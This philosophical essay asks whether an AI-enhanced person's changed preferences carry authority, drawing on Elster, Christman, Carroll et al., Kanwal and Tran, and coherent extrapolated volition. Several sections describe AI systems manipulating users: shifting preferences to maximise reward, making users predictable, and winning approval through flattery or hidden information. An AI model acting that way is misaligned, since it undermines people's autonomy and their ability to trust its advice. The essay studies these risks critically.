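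But then her list may not settle Mara's original case, which sets friendship against skill and beauty. If the two lives are about equally worthwhile, it seems natural to let Mara's own preference break the tie. Bykvist points out that this leads to the same problem preference theorists face, because the present Mara and the enhanced Mara would break the tie in opposite ways.

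## How to tell improved judgement from manipulated preference

The present Mara and the enhanced Mara disagree about how to spend an evening, and we can't settle which of them to trust by counting their preferences. It may help to ask how the enhanced Mara got her preferences. If she loves composing because she now hears more in music, she seems to have become a better judge, but if the AI made her love it because it found composers easier to please, it has manipulated her. She might want to compose equally strongly in both cases, so the difference must lie in the process that changed her.

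### Learning and resignation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox feels less frustrated, but he has learned nothing about the grapes. He has an adaptive preference, meaning he has adjusted his wants to what is available. A fox who tasted the grapes and found them sour would have the same preference, but he would have formed it by learning about the grapes.

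Like the first fox, Mara could resign herself to not having something by ceasing to want it, either before or after the programme. She may care little for composing because she decided long ago that she had no ear for music, and it hurt less not to want it. The programme would then put composing within her reach. But she may also resign herself to a loss after the enhancement, if her friends stop inviting her out and she tells herself that the pub was always dull.

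Elster suggested a way to tell resignation from learning. If someone has only resigned herself to losing an option, her old preference should return when the option does, whereas a preference she has learned should last. So the friends could invite the enhanced Mara again. If she goes eagerly, her talk of dull evenings was sour grapes. If she still declines, she may have learned something, but habit could also explain it. A man who comes home after thirty years in prison may still prefer a fixed timetable, which wouldn't show that prison had improved his judgement.

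*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between ways that preferences change. When a person's preferences change because she learns or reflects, an AI can try to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. But people's values also drift, and people sometimes change them deliberately or adapt them to oppressive surroundings, a problem Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum discuss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no sense in which the new preferences in these cases are more informed or rational than the old ones. Mara's programme is hard to place because it would teach her what a fugue sounds like and might also change what she values.

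### The history of a preference

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman argues that whether a person is autonomous with respect to a desire depends on how she came to have it. Roughly, she is autonomous if she didn't resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance also must not come from something that impairs self-reflection. This rules out a desire produced by hypnosis if the hypnotist also removed her ability to object.

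The safeguard works less well for enhancement, because the programme would improve Mara's ability to reflect. The enhanced Mara could review how she came to love composing, more clearly than she has ever thought about anything, and find nothing to resist. Even then, the programme might have supplied the attitudes she brings to the review.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ben Colburn objects to subliminal and unconscious ways of changing preferences because the person doesn't know what caused the change, and so can't correctly understand why she has the preference. On his account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. Mara would know that the programme had changed her, because the AI told her it probably would, but she might still misunderstand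 why she loves fugues. She could say that she loves the way the voices answer one another, when she actually loves fugues because the AI made counterpoint feel rewarding.

### Five signs of a fair process

These accounts and ordinary ideas about consent suggest five signs that a change of preference is legitimate: the person consented beforehand, endorses the change afterwards, knows what caused it, changed her mind for reasons, or can reverse it. All five are useful in easy cases, but a process can show any one of them and still be manipulative, or lack it and be harmless.

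Mara could consent to the programme, since she knows roughly what it would do to her tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose something similar for recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online. If a system could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. But Ashton and Franklin also point out that the system could first change what the user wants to want and then obtain her consent. For example, an AI might play Mara songs about wasted talent for months before offering her the programme. Consent also isn't always necessary, since a friend who talks Mara out of a prejudice doesn't need to ask permission first.

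The pod people discussed earlier were delighted with their new values, so endorsing a change afterwards doesn't prove that it improved someone's judgement. Regretting the change doesn't prove manipulation either. A woman who learns that her late father was a fraud may stop admiring him and wish she had never found out, although nobody has manipulated her.

Requiring people to know what caused a preference rules out subliminal messages, but Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. A gambler may have read all about the design of slot machines and still be unable to leave one. People also grow fond of a colleague or a street without knowing why, and there is usually nothing wrong with that.

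Requiring that the change work through reasons wouldn't always rule out manipulation. Franklin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. An AI that argued with Mara would engage that capacity, but if it gave her ten good points in favour of composing and withheld ten in favour of the pub, she could reason faultlessly from true statements to the conclusion it was steering her towards. A change can also be fine without any reasons. On Thursday someone may want to resign, and on Friday she may no longer want to because she has slept well.

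Being able to go back gives Mara some protection, but reversibility doesn't distinguish learning from manipulation. A game designed to produce a week's craving manipulates its players even if the craving passes, and learning to read is almost impossible to undo, since a reader can't look at a street sign and see only shapes. Reversibility can also conflict with Elster's test, which treats a lasting preference as a sign of learning. If the AI restored Mara's old hearing and she at once stopped caring about fugues, the change would have been safe, but she would seem to have learned little from it.

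### An upgrade that supplies no reasons

Conversation can give Mara reasons to compose, while a drug might give her only the desire. A direct increase in capacity, such as a better memory for sound, may instead let her follow a fugue or a long argument to the end, and so respond to reasons she used to miss, even though it isn't itself a reason to compose. Similarly, glasses help a short-sighted person judge what is on the horizon without giving them any argument about it.

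The programme would therefore fail the usual version of the requirement to work through reasons, though it might still achieve the requirement's purpose. It fits the other four signs no better. Before the programme, Mara can consent only to a description of what she will hear. Afterwards, she endorses the result using faculties the programme gave her. She knows that it changed her but may be unable to trace how. If she went back, she would lose some of the ability she needs to judge whether that was wise.

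We could instead check whether the upgrade has made Mara a better judge of both sides. Suppose she reads ten bad arguments for composing and ten for the pub before the programme, and finds the flaw in five of each. If she finds eight of each afterwards, her judgement has probably improved, and her new preference deserves more weight. If she finds nine of the flaws in the arguments for the pub but only three in those for composing, the programme has probably biased her towards composing. Her total would still have risen from 10 to 12, so an AI that reported only the total would conceal the bias. However, even a good result can't rule out that the AI improved her judgement and separately gave her a craving for counterpoint.

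### When the AI has something to gain

An AI that guides Mara may do better on its own measure of success if she changes. Ashton and Franklin note that a recommender system can predict its users more accurately if it makes them more predictable, and that researchers have shown this in simulations.

Suppose an AI's score is the satisfaction Mara reports each evening. It could raise that score by teaching her to love something easier to provide than football, such as a steady hum, even if the lesson made her miserable for an evening. As with Parfit's addictive drug, the small daily satisfactions would eventually outweigh the initial misery. An AI that adds up scores over a long enough period could therefore favor this change without disliking football or wanting to harm her.

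An AI could also steer Mara without changing her preferences directly. Franklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people on average prefer activities they find easier. If the AI improved Mara's hearing, she would probably turn towards music; if it improved her spatial memory, she might turn towards chess or football tactics. Each upgrade could be a real improvement and leave her equally good at spotting bad arguments on both sides, but the AI would still have chosen which kind of person she became. It could reduce this influence by showing her every capacity it could raise, forecasting what she would come to enjoy after each upgrade, and letting her choose, though she would still depend on it for the list and the forecasts.

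### Preferences about how preferences change

Franklin and colleagues want anyone judging such influence to consider people's own views about it. These include meta-preferences, which are about what to want, and what they call preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. A person can want a new preference but object to some ways of acquiring it. In Ashton and Franklin's paper, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that suggested good mushroom recipes would help, while one that took care to preserve the dislike would hinder. But someone with this wish might be glad to acquire the taste by cooking and still object to a pill.

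One advantage of this approach is that people can set different limits. Mara might accept an implant but refuse flattery, while her neighbour might do the opposite. Franklin and colleagues also argue that theories of what a person would want under ideal conditions already depend on such preferences. Most of these theories favour calm reflection, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. Mara may trust what she wants on cup-final night more than what she wants after quietly weighing pros and cons.

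It is less clear what to do when Mara's preferences conflict. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they give no rule for weighing them. The consent loophole also remains, since an AI could change how Mara wants her preferences to form. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could alter them. Recording Mara's meta-preferences before the AI starts advising her would help, though she could also change them later for good reasons.

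### Rewards that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) states the problem mathematically. Researchers often model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process, in which the AI moves from one situation to another by choosing actions, and a fixed function assigns a reward to each step. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers whatever affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The next situation and the next θ both depend on the current situation, the current θ and the AI's action. The AI's actions can therefore change how the person evaluates those actions.

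Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob assigns a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing more theories. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives a total reward of 30, while showing him theories every time gives −100, then 100, then 100, for a total of 100. An AI that maximises total reward, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

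They compare eight objectives that designers might give the AI and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluations count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | The AI converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
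| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her to improve on how she would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the next step only | The AI offers clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
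| Privileged reward | Those of one chosen cognitive state | Somebody has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state the AI could bring about | Doing nothing may be the only permitted policy |

The initial-reward objective judges outcomes by Mara's present preferences, but it doesn't stop an AI from influencing her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though the reward by his new standards would be −10 per step. Agar's rule that people should give priority to their earlier attitudes has a similar problem when those attitudes favour a life that will change them.

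Coherent extrapolated volition is one example of the privileged-reward objective, because it privileges what people would want under idealized conditions. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective if the chosen reward function leads to good behaviour, but choosing one requires the value judgement that designers hoped to avoid.

Under their own proposal, ParetoUD, the AI may adopt a plan only if it scores at least as high as the AI doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one for which no alternative scores higher under one of these reward functions without scoring lower under another. An upgrade that helped Mara remember old line-ups might pass, because the football lover and the composer could both welcome it. The composing programme would fail, because the present Mara prefers her life without it.

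This protects Mara well, but it gives a veto to versions of her that nobody intends to create. If the AI could make her loathe football, the football-hating Mara might object to better football evenings, and the AI would then have to leave her memory unchanged. An AI with more ways of changing her may therefore be able to offer her fewer improvements.

Carroll and colleagues' most important example is about exercise. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and being nudged at minus 100. Once energized, she rates being left alone at minus 100 and being nudged at 100. Bob's ratings are exactly the same, but many people would side with the energized Diana and against the conspiracy-minded Bob. If they are right, no rule that looks only at the rewards and how they change can give the correct answer in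 both cases. The rule would also have to consider something else, such as the falsity of the theories or the value of exercise. The tired Diana might still reasonably object that she wanted to be left alone.

A fuller description of each case could include such differences, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could capture everything relevant. They are still cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

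Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to build on that ordinary practice by suggesting that an AI should be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with a person's preferences. A good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what someone wants, recognizes that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best. It lets the person's values grow without manipulating them. This seems right for Mara, whose two possible lives may be about equally good. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say values should grow through "normatively acceptable" processes, so we still need to know which processes those are. It would also be hard for an AI to stay neutral about a programme it was offering.

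### Setting limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will shape what people want and look for ways to limit how they do it. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. An AI would try to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid creating conflict between the layers, act in ways the person would endorse afterwards, limit how far it shifts their preferences, avoid increasing the factual errors behind those preferences, and keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, although designers would impose them whether or not the person shared them.

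Their condition of reflective endorsement is

*D*<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ ε<sub>refl</sub>.

Here τ is everything that happened, θ<sub>*T*</sub> is the person's preference state at the end, *D*<sub>refl</sub> is how dissatisfied she is then with what happened, and ε<sub>refl</sub> is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. The condition allows experiences that are worth having only in retrospect, such as a year of dull piano scales. But it has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the conspiracy-minded Bob would endorse his own conversion. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on when one asks, and mention requiring endorsement over a period instead. That would rule out a brief infatuation but not a lasting conversion.

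The other constraints would therefore have to stop the programme that makes Mara want to count blades of grass. Avoiding factual errors wouldn't stop it, because she need not believe anything false about grass. Inner coherence might favour grass over composing, since a thorough programme would leave the grass-counter with no regrets, while the composer might still miss her friends. Keeping her options open favours composing, which gives her new skills. But this constraint weakens as the AI grows more certain of what she wants, and if she were content counting grass, the AI would have little doubt.

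The remaining option is to limit influence. Kanwal and Tran measure influence by adding up, over time, the gap between Mara's expected preferences under the AI's policy and those under a baseline policy. A small, permanent improvement in her taste that produces a gap of 1 every month for five years would count as 60 units of influence, while an obsession that produces a gap of 10 every month for five months would count as only 50. A further limit caps the gap at every moment. Kanwal and Tran describe this cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it restricts how far Mara's preferences may move from the baseline, however slowly they change.

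The size of an influence therefore depends largely on the baseline. The composing programme is a large influence compared with Mara's life without any help, but it might count as a small one compared with what a good human teacher would have done, which is the baseline Kanwal and Tran suggest for education. They also say that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They offer the framework as a starting point and leave others to work out the baselines, measures and limits.

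### Answers that change by themselves

Anyone who checks whether Mara endorses the programme also has to allow for answers that would have changed anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

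Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, answers to a repeated question changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average. They changed more often when the choice was harder. Less stable answers also went with weighing more features and, to a modest extent, with taking longer to decide, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the changes.

Some participants gradually relied on fewer features. They might have worked out what mattered most to them, or they might have been tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI should follow the first kind of change but perhaps ignore the second, and that we can't tell the two apart from people's choices alone. AI models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants with unstable answers than for those with stable ones. The study lasted only days and asked laypeople about hypothetical patients,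 so we can't use it to estimate how much someone's view of her own life would change over a year.

Suppose, though, that Mara's answers about whether composing would be better for her are as unsteady as answers to the hardest of these questions, so that she gives her usual answer only 80 per cent of the time. If an AI asked her once before the programme and once after, her two answers would differ 32 per cent of the time even if the programme had changed nothing. If it asked five times before and five times after, the majority answers would differ only about 11 per cent of the time, provided her answers were independent of one another. Repeating the question would help the AI distinguish a change from noise, but would not show whether learning or manipulation had caused the change.

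### Endorsement after AI guidance

Talking with the AI could also change Mara's answers. Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues warn that, without special precautions, this training may lead a system to win approval by any available means, including flattery, an air of authority and hiding information. The AI may instead persuade Mara with good reasons, which isn't manipulation. But if its training rewarded it for winning approval, her agreement after a long talk with it is weaker evidence that the programme suits her.

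To find out how much less, researchers could give people in her position different guides. Half would talk to an AI that argued for the programme, and half to an equally capable AI that argued against it. If 80 per cent of the first group accepted and only 30 per cent of the second, then for at least half of these people the decision depended on the guide they got. Their endorsement would be poor evidence that they had discovered something about themselves. If about 70 per cent of each group accepted, their endorsement would be much better evidence, though both guides might still share a mistake or leave out the same consideration.

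Mara could do something similar on her own. She could write down her view before talking to any AI, hear the best case for each choice, and wait a few weeks before answering again. She should also talk to her friends at the pub, although they have their own reasons for wanting her to stay. All of this would be harder after the programme, because both guides would be talking to someone whose tastes the AI had already changed.

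## Whether an enhanced person's reflective equilibrium has authority

Suppose the programme passes every check for manipulation. The enhanced Mara spends a year thinking about how to live and reaches reflective equilibrium. She now believes that a good life requires making something, and that most of her evenings at the pub were wasted. The present Mara and her friends think that no evening with old friends is wasted. It isn't obvious why any of them should defer to the enhanced Mara just because she has thought harder.

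### Better fitting and new judgements

Enhancement could make Mara better at making her opinions consistent. Someone with twenty opinions about how to live has 190 pairs to check for conflict and 1,140 sets of three, and some conflicts appear only among three. Mara might think that she ought to keep her promises, that she has promised to be at the pub every Thursday, and that she ought to join a choir that meets on Thursdays. She could hold any two of these opinions without contradiction, but not all three. With a better memory and sharper reasoning, she would find such conflicts sooner. The present Mara could accept the corrections, because she already thinks that her opinions shouldn't contradict one another.

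But enhancement also gives her new judgements that her principles must fit. When she first hears all four voices of a fugue, she judges that it would be a pity to live and die without hearing this. That judgement passes Rawls's tests, since she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. However, those tests guard against ordinary distortions such as fear and self-interest, and can't show whether a new faculty is trustworthy. If she adopts a principle that fits the new judgement, she may have to give up older judgements. Mara could therefore reach a new view of life without making any mistake in her reasoning, even though her old view contained no mistake either.

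The philosopher Norman Daniels described wide equilibrium as a fit among three sets of beliefs: considered judgements, moral principles and background theories, for example about psychology or society. The background theories need some support that doesn't come from the judgements they help to test. For Mara, the most useful background theory would be about what the programme did. If engineers showed that it had only sharpened her hearing, her judgement about fugues would still count. If they found that it also made counterpoint feel rewarding, she would have reason to discount the judgement, however well it fitted everything else she believed.

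Critics of the method, including Richard Brandt, object that making beliefs coherent proves little if nobody had good reason to trust them to begin with. Suppose five witnesses answer a yes-or-no question on which the other evidence is evenly balanced. If each is right 60 per cent of the time and they independently give the same answer, that answer has an 88 per cent chance of being right. If each is right only half the time, the chance stays at 50 per cent. If four of them copied the fifth, who is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance is 60 per cent. The enhanced Mara's opinions about music, leisure and achievement may all come from the same change in her hearing, in which case she should count them more like one witness than five.

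Daniels thought it premature to dismiss moral judgements just because nobody could yet explain what makes them reliable. This is a fair defence of judgements that people have lived by and argued over for centuries, but a weaker one of a judgement that depends on a sense nobody had until last year. The objection applies to the present Mara too, though, since her love of the pub and several of her opinions about friendship may come from the street she happened to grow up on.

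### The same upgrades in a different order

Suppose the AI can improve Mara's musical perception and her abstract reasoning, but only one at a time. At the start, her judgements in favour of friendship have a total weight of 6, and she has none in favour of composing. The musical upgrade adds judgements in favour of composing with a total weight of 8. The reasoning upgrade leads her to adopt whichever principle her judgements support best at that point. After that, she halves the weight of any judgement that conflicts with her principle.

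If the music comes first, she has 8 for composing and 6 for friendship when she looks for a principle. She decides that a good life is one spent making something, and ends up with 8 for composing and 3 for friendship. If the reasoning comes first, she has only her judgements about friendship when she looks for a principle. She decides that a good life is one shared loyally with other people. When the music arrives, she enjoys it but treats its pull as a distraction, and ends up with 4 for composing and 6 for friendship.

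Either way, Mara has had the same upgrades and heard the same music. Both views are also stable. Whenever she checks her view, her judgements still support her principle, given how she now weighs them.

Waiting for both upgrades before adopting any principle wouldn't be a neutral solution. Mara would have 8 against 6 whichever upgrade came first, and she would compose, but this procedure gives full weight to judgements she formed in the excitement of a new sense. Someone who thinks principles should protect people from such excitement would want one in place beforehand. In real life, her judgements might also change while she waited. After two years away from the pub, the 6 for friendship might have fallen to 3 even without a principle.

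A realist about value thinks that some lives are better than others regardless of what anyone believes. She can rank the two orders by how reliably they lead to the truth, but there is no agreed example of a better life against which to check a whole outlook, as we would check a tape measure against something of known length. The realist can still conclude that at least one of these Maras has gone wrong, unless the two lives are equally good. Each Mara should be less confident once she knows that the other was possible.

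A constructivist thinks that the right values are right because a suitable procedure would produce them. If both orders are suitable, the constructivist has to accept both results or add a condition, such as counting only the conclusions that Mara would reach in either order. That condition wouldn't tell Mara how to spend a free evening, but it would settle some questions. For instance, she would probably conclude in either order that it's wrong to miss a friend's funeral for a rehearsal.

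For a subjectivist, only Mara's own attitudes can rank the orders. If Mara now distrusts decisions she makes when dazzled, that is a reason to have her reasoning enhanced first. She could also choose that order because she knows it leads back to the pub, but then the reflection would be a formality. If she has no view about the order, neither result is a mistake, and it would be especially hard to answer Enoch's question of why subjectivists should defer to an improved self at all.

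### Whether better reasoning brings better values

The order would matter less if enough reasoning led everyone to the same values. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers asks what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans. According to the summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, most of his discussion of how to give machines good values assumes that values are independent of intelligence, as David Hume argued. If Immanuel Kant was right instead, people will have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but the more rational the machine is, the better its values will be.

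On Hume's view, reasoning can tell Mara what the world is like and how to get what she wants, but it can't by itself make composing worth wanting. Learning facts can still change her desires, a part of Hume's view that one commenter says an Oxford University Press blog post (2015) overlooks. But two people who knew all the same facts and reasoned perfectly could still want different things forever. On Kant's view, they would have to agree about what morality requires, though that wouldn't settle how Mara should spend her evenings. Kant thought people have a duty to develop their talents, but left them considerable freedom about which talents and how far.

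*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) takes a position close to Hume's, the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which artificial minds are possible, so it could be true even if every intelligence upgrade changed Mara's values. But if it is true, she can't infer that her new values are better just because she is now more intelligent.

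People tend to make that inference anyway. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites research showing that laypeople associate intelligence with being careful and correct, and stupidity with being dishonest or unreliable. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute this partly to the affect heuristic, a habit of judging things by how one feels about them. People like intelligence, so they expect intelligent people to have other good qualities. Mara's friends might defer to her only because of this habit.

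Muehlhauser and Helm also discuss J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher who suggested that machines may be more moral than people. Part of his evidence was that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. They reply that this correlation might be explained by human brains and social systems, which have little to do with machine intelligence. Mara would still have a human brain and live among people, so Hall's evidence is more relevant to her than to a machine. But if intelligent people commit fewer crimes because they have better jobs and more to lose, making her more intelligent may not improve her character much.

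Even if Kant was right, better values might be unwelcome. The Oxford University Press post imagines superintelligences designed to be friendly that one day realize human beings don't matter, and reluctantly set them aside for some higher purpose. Kant would have rejected that conclusion, because he thought every rational being matters for its own sake. But the example separates authority about what morality requires from authority about what is good for a person. An enhanced Mara might correctly conclude that morality requires her to give up both the pub and the trio to nurse the sick. That conclusion would bind her, but it wouldn't show that nursing made her own life go better.

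### Acting on what people would want

Muehlhauser and Helm care where reflection would lead because they think a sufficiently powerful AI would enforce moral principles literally, and that enforcing any existing moral theory would have consequences nobody wants. They compare such an AI to a genie that enforces, exactly and forever, whatever moral principles people give it. If people tell the genie to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. An AI with the goal of satisfying human desires might find it easiest to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

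Muehlhauser and Helm recommend using people's ideal preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more, had more of the desires they wish they had, and had formed their desires in ways they approve of. People's present values are partly accidents of evolution and culture, and people often wish they were different. In one of their examples, a man who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury wishes he did. They think that extrapolating these values could remove contradictions, allow for moral progress and bring people closer together. If one person wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. Extrapolated values might also be simpler, and so easier to give to a machine.

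Simpler values would more obviously help the engineer than Mara. Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether someone who could choose his own preferences would still demand regular ice cream. He might not, but liking it because of evolution and upbringing is no reason to stop. Mara has her friends partly by accident, and a tidier set of values that left them out wouldn't obviously be more her own. The religious example also relies on both people being wrong about a fact, so it gives less reason to expect agreement between people who disagree about how much friendship is worth compared with beauty.

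The brain seems to have several systems for valuing things, including one that plans ahead and another that blindly repeats whatever worked before. Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that if the planning system is more consistent, researchers might extract a person's real preferences from it and extrapolate those. The planning system resembles the inner rational agent that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubted. The proposal also assumes that Mara would endorse that system's preferences, but part of her loyalty to her friends may consist in turning up on Thursdays without working out whether it's worthwhile.

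The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the initial goal for a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition.

The AI would find humanity's volition by working out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster, which Yudkowsky extends to thinking smarter. It would also model them as more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the killing isn't part of his volition. Because people form many of their values around other people, the AI would also model them as having "grown up farther together". It would act where their extrapolated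 wishes converge and support one another.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI should extrapolate people the way they want to be extrapolated. Before working out what follows from one of Fred's desires, it would check whether he wants that desire to count. This could greatly limit the enhanced Mara's authority. Suppose the present Mara is happy for the AI to consider what she would want with more facts and more patience, but not with different hearing. Her later love of fugues would then not count toward her volition.

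Extrapolations can also go wrong in ways that Yudkowsky calls spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability. Mara's extrapolation has some because her view of a good life depends on the order of her upgrades. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, someone might not want a banana if she got one, but complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium one she would need extended education and argument, and at a long one she would find the result incomprehensible.

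Yudkowsky thinks distance and spread should weaken encouragement more than warnings. Suppose people's distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably be a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. Similarly, the enhanced Mara might be entitled to say "don't sell the piano" but not "practise for four hours a day". This works well when a warning leaves most options open, but some warnings don't, such as "don't waste another evening at the pub". Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky came to doubt that such rules belonged in the AI's initial goal, because they might make the programmers' first mistakes too hard to correct.

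An AI following CEV would probably leave Mara's evenings alone, since her possible views about them diverge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, makes the same point about pizza. Nearly everyone might want the AI to stop other machines from turning them into paperclips, but if people still disagree about pizza toppings after extrapolation, the AI shouldn't interfere with that choice.

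Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect convergence on larger matters. Many disagreements come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses people wish they didn't have. Hatreds between groups also tend to cancel out, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. But he accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. In that case the attempt should fail visibly, and the programmers could try only a few other definitions of wanting. Arbital explains that if they tried a dozen, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

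Even if people's values converged, they might converge on something terrible. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would form one coherent group and vote to disenfranchise the rest. CEV isn't a simple majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, but a large majority with strong preferences could still win. This is Brandt's objection on a larger scale, because many people's values can cohere without being good.

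Yudkowsky also denies that CEV has any moral authority. He would not feel obliged to change his opinions to match it, and he thinks people should invent their own philosophies. If they consulted their extrapolated volitions instead, the answer might one day be that they had no other way to settle such questions.

### Choosing how to idealize

Whoever extrapolates Mara's values has to decide what counts as improving her. An AI could give her every relevant fact, remove the desires she dislikes, let many possible versions of her vote, or imagine her after forty years of quiet thought. These procedures may well give different answers. If there is no independent truth about what is good for her, none can be more accurate than the others. Choosing one therefore expresses a value, such as a preference for calm over passion or for consistency over loyalty.

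Even if Mara knew every fact, she would still have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle and how much to give her persistent feeling that it's wrong.

An enhanced person could use whichever procedure she approves of today. But she may approve of different procedures on different days, and it's unclear why her opinions about procedures should overrule her opinions about friends. If a procedure she trusts leads her to conclude that she should drop her friends, she could reasonably decide that the procedure is flawed.

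Mara could also use the procedure that an improved version of her would choose. But we can't say which one that is until we have decided how to improve her. The improved Mara's approval wouldn't settle which procedure is right either, since a contented grass-counter would probably approve of the process that produced her.

Yudkowsky noticed that the AI can't ask what Mara would consider wise if she were wiser without already knowing what wisdom is, and he proposed to avoid this circularity by working in steps. The AI first asks what she would consider wise if she knew more and thought faster. It then puts the question to that Mara, and keeps track of how far she has moved from the original. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He doesn't mind this as long as people end up with a nice place to live, though someone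 would still have to judge whether it is nice.

A defender of idealization can reply that the procedures may agree on a lot. Hardly any plausible version of Mara would let a friend drown to finish a trio, and where all the versions agree, it doesn't matter which one decides. Some vagueness is also tolerable, just as people can tell day from night without knowing exactly when one becomes the other. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we learn nothing from idealization. It helps much less with Mara's evenings, because sensible procedures may disagree about them. We also use our own values when we decide which versions of her are plausible.

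If Mara is sure she wants to stand by her friends and the careful procedures don't converge, she could lose what she cares about most by following one chosen arbitrarily. Someone who has no firm values yet may have nothing to lose by deferring to a procedure. If the procedures converge, that person benefits from following them, and if they don't, any result is as good as any other.

Someone who believes in objective goods can escape the argument by holding that some procedures can be better than others at finding them, but she still has to show which ones are. For everyone else, it is probably sensible to treat idealized selves as advisers. Mara can listen to several and decide how much to trust each. She could still be mistaken about ordinary matters, such as how much she would miss the pub. But choosing which adviser to trust would partly determine what she values, as well as help her discover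 it.

### Predicting the enhanced person or creating her

Without enhancing Mara, an AI could predict what the enhanced Mara would want and act on the prediction, by cancelling the present Mara's place on the quiz team and ordering her a piano. It could instead enhance Mara with her agreement and let her decide for herself.

CEV relies on prediction, at least at first. When Samantha Atkins asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead, he answered that CEV would give humanity breathing space to grow up. Once people's decisions matched their volitions closely enough, their direct votes would replace prediction.

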